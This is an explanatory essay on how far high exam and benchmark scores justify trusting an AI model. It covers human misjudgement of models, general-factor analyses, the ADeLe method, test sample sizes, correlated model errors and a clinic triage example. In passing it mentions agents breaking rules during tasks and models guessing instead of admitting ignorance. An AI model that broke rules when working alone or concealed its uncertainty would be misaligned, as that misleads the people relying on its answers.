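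For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed participants more of those. The 18,972 judgements they collected show which questions people see as related, but because of this selection they don't show how often people change their minds in ordinary use.

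People's generalisations were regular enough for BERT to predict them fairly well. It predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of pairs) than after a right one (32%). In line with the teacher's rule, people would probably change their view of a model's ability in chemistry if it got a simple question about colours wrong, but probably not if it got the question right.

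People sometimes misjudged badly what a model could do after seeing it answer one question. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question suited to a philosophy exam, about David Hume's theory of morality. People who saw this became more confident that it could tell which of two short stories described something clearly morally wrong. It could not, although most adults could do so without any training.

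Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain how a more capable model can do worse in practice. Two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user notices and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Its user sees the advanced answers, assumes it can do the simpler calculus too, and gives it everything.

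With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones. The second gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second is at least as good as the first on every question, yet a third of its answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the user is better off with the weaker model.

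The researchers looked for the same effect in eight real models. They compared BERT's estimates of people's confidence with the models' actual answers to score each model from 0 to 1. A model scored well if people would be confident in its right answers and doubtful about its wrong ones. For users willing to rely on a model when they are 50% sure of it, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.569) and Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the lowest (0.466). For users who want to be 99% sure, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 versus 0.379).

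This second result is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's wrong answers, and the gap is one or two percentage points of confidence. The score also isn't adjusted for GPT-4's smaller number of wrong answers. Nobody in the study chose what to use a model for. The result is good evidence that people were no better at spotting where GPT-4 would fail than where weaker models would, but it doesn't show that a hospital would have been safer with Alpaca.

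### Too much trust and too little

People are most impressed when a model answers questions that most people could not, and professional exams are full of them. When a model passes one, someone who judges it as they would a person will assume that it can also handle the easier parts of the job. A single absurd answer can cause the opposite error. An office manager who sees a model miscount the names on a short list may stop using it to summarise contracts, even if it does that well.

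None of these experiments measured how much people relied on a model after learning it had passed an exam. The claim that exam results lead people to trust a model too much is an inference from reactions to single questions.

In a closer test, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) showed people a model's scores before they used it. The 162 participants read a page with a model's name and its ratings from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, based partly on public rankings. For two-thirds of them, the page described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were about to use. Before using the model, those who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one.

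All of them then worked with the model on three tasks: creating an image, writing a job application message and inventing funny acronyms. The gap in ratings narrowed but did not close, even though the people given the flattering description had used weaker models on average. People's performance on the tasks did not predict how their opinions changed, and the description did not significantly affect the quality of their work. So scores shown in advance can leave a lasting impression, but these were creative tasks in a single session, and the study doesn't show whether people would accept more wrong answers from a model with a good score.

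People also carry their trust in an AI from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People who ended one task 10 percentage points more confident in the AI began the next 3 to 4 points more confident.

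The researchers treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as an error. In this experiment, success at one task was no evidence of success at the next. In other settings, some carry-over may be sensible, since a system that does well at one thing is often good in general.

Older evidence suggests that people can also trust algorithms too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people were especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

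### Whether experience corrects the error

The evidence so far suggests that people learn too little even from regular use. Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues saw the correct answer after every attempt and still changed their minds only about half as much as they should have. Suppose someone thinks an AI is 80% accurate and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on four earlier answers. After one wrong answer, the estimate should fall to 64% (four-fifths of 80%). If the person adjusted it by only half as much, it would fall to 72%.

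This slowness is compatible with the strong reactions to Dewey's strangest answers, because Biswas and colleagues measured the average response to all right and wrong answers and did not separate absurd mistakes from ordinary ones. People may learn too much from a model's absurd mistakes even if they learn too slowly from its ordinary ones.

Familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to help much either. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the description on the page affected frequent and infrequent chatbot users about equally. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in problems about risk, patience and generosity. On every problem, the average prediction was closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's, and the researchers found no sign that experienced users predicted better. The problems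 had no correct answers, so this is only indirect evidence about how people judge a model's competence.

In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), people made better decisions when they knew an AI system's accuracy. But those who also knew the quality of its data still used it less than they should have, perhaps because they disliked taking risks.

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that training users, or simply telling them about a model's typical failures, might make their expectations more accurate, but they tested neither. They instead tested removing the AI's name and human-like appearance, both of which chatbot developers have commercial reasons to keep.

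## What a high exam score does support

A high exam score is strong evidence for a few limited conclusions if the questions were new to the model, the conditions were clear and the marking was fair.

### What the model can do

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 new questions on contract law right, each with four options. Blind guessing would earn about 50 marks, and the chance of reaching 180 that way is practically zero. If the model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, its expected score would be

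k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

A score of 90% therefore means that k is about 87%. The model may know fewer answers outright if it can often rule out some options, but that also takes some knowledge of the law.

If the examiners had drawn 200 other questions from the same pool, the model would probably have scored between 86% and 94%. So the score shows that the model can answer this kind of question, and it rules out broad ignorance of contract law. The model could still know nothing about one narrow topic, because a topic with eight questions accounts for only 4% of the marks.

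Kane thinks that a low score is better evidence about a person's readiness for practice than a high one. When the question is only what a model can do, a high score is often better evidence. A model may score badly because of a clumsy prompt, a missing image or a setting that limits its reasoning, and fixing the problem may raise the score a lot. A high score on new questions is much harder to attribute to something other than the model's ability.

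### Comparing models and tracking progress

Exams also help compare models that take them under the same conditions. Sühr and colleagues, who oppose giving human tests to AI, accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. They cite a study in which Recht and others rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed a lot on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

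They add that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and competing companies train their models on different data. Rankings also depend on the mix of questions. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of academic and professional questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If each of those questions counts equally, a model that is 10 percentage points better than another at law can be up to 58 points worse at chemistry without scoring lower on the two subjects combined.

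A test stops being useful for comparing the leading models once they all score near the top. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measures a benchmark's usefulness by the spread of scores among models released at about the same time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks into one index. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating a model's index value to its expected score, so harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models when older ones reach their ceiling.

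### The general factor

Such an index makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. People's scores follow this pattern, as the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904. Psychologists summarise it with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for as much as possible of the variance in people's scores across a set of tests, typically 40% to 50%.

Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in AI in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They downloaded public results for 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. The 12 tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people.

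A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor, and the square of the loading is the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. The estimated loadings averaged 0.81, and their squares averaged 65.6%.

The general factor is better supported than the rest of the researchers' statistical model. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath it, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a model with only one factor fitted the data badly. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and made some adjustments after seeing the data.

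The high correlations are partly due to the choice of tests. Half had at least 300 questions, so chance had little effect on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor. The models were also mostly small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

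In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to more recent benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they are.

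Two other analyses also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models, and Krakauer compared small groups of models from different periods.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
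| Burnham | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The shares of variance are not strictly comparable, because the analyses used different methods and tests. Krakauer suggests that the general factor weakened when developers began to specialise in reasoning models, but he says he has too few models to confirm this. With only four models, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the test scores were unrelated.

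Progress over time also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will be in the same order on almost any test. At that correlation, the model that scores higher on one exam would also score higher on another about three times in four. The rate is probably lower for two models released in the same month.

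### Why models' scores rise together

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

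The difference matters to someone who wants to use a model for a task that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, high exam scores would be a good reason to expect the model to succeed, but in the contingent world this would be true only if the developer had also worked on something similar.

Burnham's second component gave slight evidence for the contingent world, but it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. He named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This pattern fits the common view that Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents, and it suggests that this work did not carry over fully to mathematics.

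### What the general factor leaves out

Exam scores can show a strong general factor even when models make very strange mistakes. Suppose four models take a law exam and a medical exam. Each exam has 50 questions, including one very easy question about which of two dates is later.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Date question in law | Date question in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | Wrong | Wrong |
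| B | 28 | 27 | Wrong | Wrong |
| C | 37 | 39 | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | 46 | 45 | Wrong | Wrong |

The correlation between the two exams is 0.99, so one factor describes the totals almost perfectly. If all four models had got both date questions right, every total would be one mark higher but the correlation would be the same, because correlations depend only on differences between models and a mistake that every model makes creates none.

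The general factor correctly ranks D as the best of the four models. But D got four law questions wrong, and it would rank the same whichever four it had missed. The factor therefore supports comparisons between models but doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong.

Researchers can also remove odd questions before they start. Ilić and Gignac dropped some because models with higher totals were no more likely to get them right. Test developers often drop such questions to make scores more consistent, but these questions are among the most useful for finding unexpected weaknesses.

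### Matching a model's abilities to a question's demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is an attempt to describe individual models in a way that predicts which questions they will get wrong. Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study of mistakes on easy questions, developed it with a large group of AI researchers and psychologists. They published it in *Nature* as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026).

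The method first rates each question on 18 scales from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover basic abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text, finding relevant information and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of different fields, with law and medicine both grouped under applied sciences. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. The method separately records the chance that a blind guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

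One well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for working with numbers. Written rules describe each rating level and give three sample questions for it.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4o rated them all. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 across the scales.

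The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they took the questions at each level of that scale and left out any that demanded more on another scale. Otherwise, a model might fail a simple physics question only because the mathematics was hard. They plotted the share of correct answers at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. They defined the model's ability as the level at which the curve predicts 50% correct answers.

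Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, got 62% of the science questions right and has an estimated ability of 4.3 in natural science. If the test repeated its hardest questions 500 times, the score would drop below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3. Unlike a percentile or a general factor, the estimate also doesn't depend on how other models did. Estimating ability in the same way on all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

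Comparing profiles can explain a failure. If a question demands level 4 in logical reasoning and a model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however much it knows about the subject. For more exact predictions, the researchers train a separate program for each model. The program learns from the demand levels of past questions and the model's results on them, then estimates the model's chance of success on a new question.

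AUROC measures how well the program predicts which questions the model will get right. It is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The averages in this table give more weight to stronger models. The rival method is a language model trained to predict success from the text of the question.

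| Questions to predict | ADeLe, average | Rival method, average | ADeLe, for o1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The predicted chances were also well calibrated, with average errors of about 1 to 4 percentage points. ADeLe predicts much better than an overall score, which gives every question the same prediction and so has an AUROC of 0.5. But on a new benchmark, the closest of these tests to a new job, ADeLe still puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, and slightly more for o1.

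Microsoft's article *ADeLe* gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which can differ greatly from the share of correct predictions. For example, o1 got 84% of all the questions right, so someone who always predicted success would be right 84% of the time without knowing which questions o1 would miss.

ADeLe also shows which abilities an exam measures. One civil service exam in the collection is meant to test logical reasoning, but it also demands considerable ability on most of the other scales. A model could therefore fail it for lack of knowledge, and a high score would be evidence of other abilities as well as logical reasoning.

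The method covers only text, and the collection has few questions that are very easy or hard enough to challenge the best models. The science estimate for Llama 3.1 rests on 3,785 questions, of which only 57 were at level 2 and none were lower. The low-demand end of the curve therefore rests mostly on the assumption that success rises as demands fall. A model that sometimes failed very easy science questions could have the same curve. ADeLe can identify questions that are probably too hard for a model, but it provides much weaker evidence that the model will answer easy ones correctly.

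### Whether one to three factors can describe a model

In a blog post about the method, the ADeLe Team objects to explaining AI models with one to three factors. The team argues that factor analysis works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests, whereas AI models change every few months and researchers often analyse whichever benchmarks are available. The analysis also misses any ability that all models of one generation have, or that all of them lack, because the models don't differ in it.

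The results vary as this would predict. The team points out that one study found three factors in language models, while Ilić found one and Burnham found two. The team similarly criticizes Epoch AI's index because its scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

Someone can consistently believe both that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their abilities are uneven, because a factor may only summarise how models differ from one another. The four models in the law and medicine example have one dominant factor and the same absurd weakness. The team therefore goes too far when it calls the two beliefs inconsistent, though its objection works against people who treat a factor as a complete list of what models can do.

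ADeLe's scales also overlap. Zhou and colleagues report that six of them predict success nearly as well as the full set. One general dimension may be enough to choose between models, but predicting which questions a model will miss requires several.

### The dispute over human tests

Both approaches treat test scores as measurements of ability. Sühr and colleagues object to this when the tests were designed for people and nobody has checked for measurement invariance. Psychologists build a test by defining a trait, writing questions that should reflect it and checking on a large sample of people that the answers vary together as the theory predicts. In a simple version of their model, a test taker's result on one question is

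result = a + b × trait + noise

where a is the question's starting level and b is how strongly it reflects the trait. Researchers estimate a and b from people's answers. If a model's answers have a different a and b, measurement invariance fails, and the same total no longer corresponds to the same amount of the trait.

A score can easily mislead. Suppose half the statements in a personality questionnaire describe outgoing people and half describe shy people, with answers from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A program that always answers 4 gets a 4 on the first half and a 2 on the second, where the scoring is reversed. Its average of 3 is close to a typical person's, but its answers don't describe a consistent personality.

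Correlations between tests don't solve the problem, because a new "intelligence" benchmark and the older ones it agrees with may all be measuring something else, such as how much computing power went into training each model. Ilić and Gignac's general factor is open to this objection, since it correlated with model size at 0.54.

There is direct evidence that human tests can fail in this way. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on established questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The scores did not match this behaviour. For sexism and racism, models with worse scores sometimes behaved better.

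This evidence is weaker against a law exam, because a model can profess opinions it doesn't act on but can't give 180 correct answers about contracts without some way of finding them. Those correct answers are still an achievement under Sühr and colleagues' argument, which undermines only the further claim that the model has a lawyer's legal ability and everything that normally comes with it.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They argue that because people are the only existing example of general intelligence, the best available model of it is Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of studies of human test results.

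"A Definition of AGI" adapts human tests to measure ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, but their results illustrate the best argument for the approach, which is that a wide range of human tests can expose weaknesses that professional exams don't cover, and so may reduce misplaced trust.

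Hendrycks and colleagues could also reply to Sühr and colleagues that their definition concerns matching what educated adults can do. A model can remember a story the next day even if its memory doesn't work like a person's. This defence supports their definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their tests investigate whether AI has the same underlying abilities as people, and Sühr and colleagues demand separate evidence for that kind of claim.

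The choice of abilities is open to dispute too. Working memory and speed make up a fifth of the AGI score, but Zhou and colleagues do not consider these concepts very informative about AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the approach draws on a century of test construction and has a clear comparison group, but notes that adapting the tests and setting the weights were later choices made specifically for AI.

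*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging scores across areas because excellence in one can hide a complete lack of ability in another. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth would score 90%. But Hendrycks and colleagues count only 100% as AGI, and they publish the result for each area, so only readers who look at the total alone would miss the gap.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and they share an author, Olawale Salaudeen. Sühr and colleagues want tests designed for AI and checked on AI, but they accept that some human concepts may apply. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. Neither paper gives an employer a reason to treat a model's exam score as proof that it can do a job.

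### Inferences from a high score

The ratings in the table apply to a high score on new questions, with fair marking and known conditions. "Supported" means the score is enough on its own, "supported with further evidence" means the score helps but is not enough alone, and "unsupported" means it adds little or nothing.

| Inference | Status | Reason or evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer this kind of question under these conditions | Supported | Luck can't explain a high score on a long exam |
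| It is not broadly ignorant of the subject | Supported | Narrow gaps are still possible |
| It is better at this exam than a model with a clearly lower score | Supported | Both models must take it under the same conditions, and neither can be near the ceiling |
| It will beat the same rival on other exams | Supported with further evidence | Scores on several different tests, from models of about the same age |
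| It will answer a particular new question correctly | Supported with further evidence | Its results on questions with similar demands |
| It can help a professional who supplies the facts and checks the answer | Supported with further evidence | A trial with such professionals |
| It rarely fails questions that people find easy | Unsupported | Exams contain few such questions |
| It gives the same answer each time, however the user words the question | Unsupported | One sitting doesn't test this |
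| It admits when it doesn't know | Unsupported | Most exams reward guessing |
| It follows the rules when it works alone | Unsupported | Exams offer few chances to cheat |
| It has the general abilities of a person with the same score | Unsupported | The questions may not measure the same thing in people and models |

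## Gathering enough evidence to rely on a model

A high exam score is a good reason to try a model on the actual work. Suppose a clinic receives about 1,000 messages a week through its website. Nurses read them and pick out the urgent ones, which need a call within the hour. The clinic is considering a language model that answered 190 of 200 questions correctly on a medical licensing exam. The clinic can let the model sort the messages alone, have it help the nurses, or not use it.

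### The worst mistakes and where to look for them

The clinic first lists the possible mistakes and the harm each would do. Marking a routine request as urgent wastes about five minutes of a nurse's time, but leaving a message about chest pain among the routine ones could kill someone. The clinic decides that one missed urgent message is as bad as 500 false alarms, which would take up about 42 hours of nursing time. People could reasonably disagree about the number, but a plain accuracy score would give the two mistakes equal weight.

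The clinic also sets its pass marks before it sees any results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends for AI agents in finance. The model may replace the nurses only if the test shows that it misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages. It may work alongside them if it catches urgent messages that they miss. Good results on routine messages can't make up for failing the 1% mark.

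The test should use real messages, spelling mistakes included, and most should be routine because most of the clinic's messages are. But if 2% are urgent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 urgent ones, and a model that caught all 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%. The clinic therefore combines 700 randomly chosen non-urgent messages with 300 urgent ones, about as many urgent messages as it receives in 15 weeks.

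Besides the messages that nurses marked urgent, the clinic checks the records of patients who went to hospital soon after writing, to find any urgent messages the nurses missed. Two doctors then label all 1,000 messages without knowing how the nurses or the model sorted them.

### How many cases are enough

Even the exam score is less precise than it looks. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, a standard 95% confidence interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

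(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 95% on 200 questions, it runs from about 91% to 97%, or from one mistake in 11 questions to one in 37. Small tests are much less precise. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent completed all 39 tasks on a test of reproducing scientific results, and its interval still went down to 91%.

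For rare failures, it is easier to ask how many cases the model must handle without a single failure. If it fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives roughly

n = 3 ÷ p

So 300 cases without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. One or two failures raise the number of cases needed:

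| Failure rate to rule out | Cases with no failures | Cases with one failure | Cases with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 126 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

In *New Paper*, a blog post about AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that in unsupervised high-stakes work, unpredictable errors stop mattering only when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. The clinic gets about 1,000 urgent messages a year, so it would need three years to test for 99.9% accuracy and 300 years to test for 99.999%.

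These numbers hold only if the cases are independent and resemble the ones the model will handle later. If half of the 300 urgent messages came from one flu outbreak, the set would provide much less evidence than 300 independent cases.

### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Running 30 messages ten times each produces 300 results, but still only 30 cases. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how much the repeats are worth. If a tester runs M cases N times each, the variance of the average score is

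(variance between cases + average variance within a case ÷ N) ÷ M

Adding tasks to a test reduces the error from variance both between and within tasks, while repeating the same tasks reduces only the error from variance within them. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model's scores on 87 tasks had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. With these variances, one run of each task gives a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 4.1, but doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 3.2.

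If a model always misses heart attacks that patients describe as indigestion, and none of the 30 messages describes one that way, repeating the test with the same messages will never reveal the problem.

The only way to find out whether a model handles the same message the same way every time is to repeat it, because an average score can hide the variation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave models expert-written programming tasks and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs, compared with 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus also earned full marks at least once on more tasks (47 against 36), but Astra earned them in all five runs on 15 tasks and Opus on only nine. Claude Fable 5.1 had the least stable results of any model on individual tasks, but the most stable overall score, because its ups and downs cancelled out.

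The clinic therefore also runs 50 of its urgent messages in four wordings, running each wording four times. It counts these 800 runs as 50 cases.

### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve measures.

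| Dimension | What the researchers measure | What the clinic would check |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same | Whether a message gets the same label every time |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls after rewording, software faults or changes of format | Whether misspellings change the label |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success and is higher for successes than for failures | Whether the model is unsure about the messages it gets wrong |
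| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | How many urgent messages it misses |

Each task's score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, so a high score is a good sign only if accuracy is also high.

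The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general office and research tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' software tools fail. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while overall reliability rose moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the others. The agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates and they broke fewer rules, but they became only slightly more consistent. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

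The overall score probably makes progress look slower than it was. It leaves out safety, which improved noticeably, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare disasters. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum and could hardly rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for their conclusions.

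Other results are more encouraging. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) looked only at tasks that a model could solve in at least two separate runs. Newer models solved such tasks more consistently on five of six benchmarks. The exception was HealthBench, the medical benchmark and the closest of the six to the clinic's work. Also, a run counted as a success if any of up to 999 submitted answers was right, whereas a patient's message is sorted only once.

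Nadgir and colleagues also found, in a small sample of five agents, that the more accurate ones were more consistent. But the agents' stated confidence didn't help identify mistakes, because none was more confident in its successes than in its failures. They were also underconfident, succeeding 93% of the time while stating an average confidence of 32%. Reliability therefore seems to rise with accuracy, but more slowly and not in every respect. The clinic can't assume that a model with a better exam score is more trustworthy when it says it is unsure.

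### Mistakes that models share

When one nurse misunderstands a symptom, colleagues may still understand it, but every copy of a model has the same misunderstanding, so all the clinics that use it will tend to miss the same kinds of message. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the errors of copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.68. Under the correction used earlier for repeated chatbot runs, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)).

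Using a different model helps less than it would if models made mistakes independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, the same comparison across 349 models found 42% agreement, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

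Chance is a weak baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both sets of questions and allowed for differences in difficulty. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. They warn that this result is not conclusive, because they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models missed a question because of a shared blind spot, the analysis would treat it as a hard question.

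The clinic doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because two models that fail on the same messages can't catch each other's mistakes in either case. Suppose a sorting model and a checking model each miss 4% of urgent messages. If their mistakes were independent, about one urgent message in 625 would get past both. If the checker misses half of the messages that the sorter misses, one in 50 gets past both.

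Programming experiments show how much of the benefit of voting can be lost when programs share mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of five programs vote on the output. Voting raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent mistakes would have allowed. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

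A second model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), models reviewing another model's work caught between 35% and 58% of factual errors, depending on the reviewer. They caught only 9% to 31% of errors that depended on knowing the circumstances of the work, the kind of knowledge an experienced nurse has.

A checking model also gives a poor estimate of how often the first model is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The clinic therefore relies on doctors' labels. If it wants a second model as a checker, it can run both models on the 300 urgent messages and count how many both miss.

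### The clinic's decision

Of the 300 urgent messages, the model marks 290 as urgent, abstains on six and misses four. A nurse immediately reads every message on which the model abstains, so those six count as caught. The miss rate is 1.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 3.4%. These results don't show that the model misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages, so it can't replace the nurses.

When the nurses first sorted the same 300 messages, they missed 12, or 4%. Two of these were among the four that the model missed. That leaves ten that only the nurses missed and two that only the model missed. If the nurses and the model were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the model is probably better at spotting urgent messages.

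It also raises more false alarms. Of the 700 non-urgent messages, it marks 21 as urgent and abstains on 14, which together make 5%, while the nurses marked 2% as urgent. The clinic can now compare its options per 1,000 ordinary messages, of which about 20 are urgent:

| Who decides that a message is urgent | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 0.80 | 20 | 420 |
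| Model alone | 0.27 | 49 | 182 |
| Either the nurses or the model | 0.13 | Up to 69 | Up to 135 |

The clinic decides to limit how it uses the model. The model screens each message as it arrives and moves those it marks as urgent or uncertain to the front of the queue. The nurses still read every message.

This arrangement will work as well as the table suggests only if the nurses read as carefully as before. They may start to skim messages that the model has not marked as urgent. The clinic can test this by adding a few invented urgent messages to the queue each month and counting how many the nurses catch.

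The model's test results rule out using it to replace nurses, but they support using it at night, when no nurse is on duty and messages would otherwise wait until morning. The clinic therefore lets the model alert the doctor on call during those hours.

If the model had missed 20 urgent messages, including all 12 that the nurses missed, the clinic would have rejected it whatever its exam score. The model would have added false alarms without catching any urgent messages that the nurses hadn't already caught.

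### Testing again after a change

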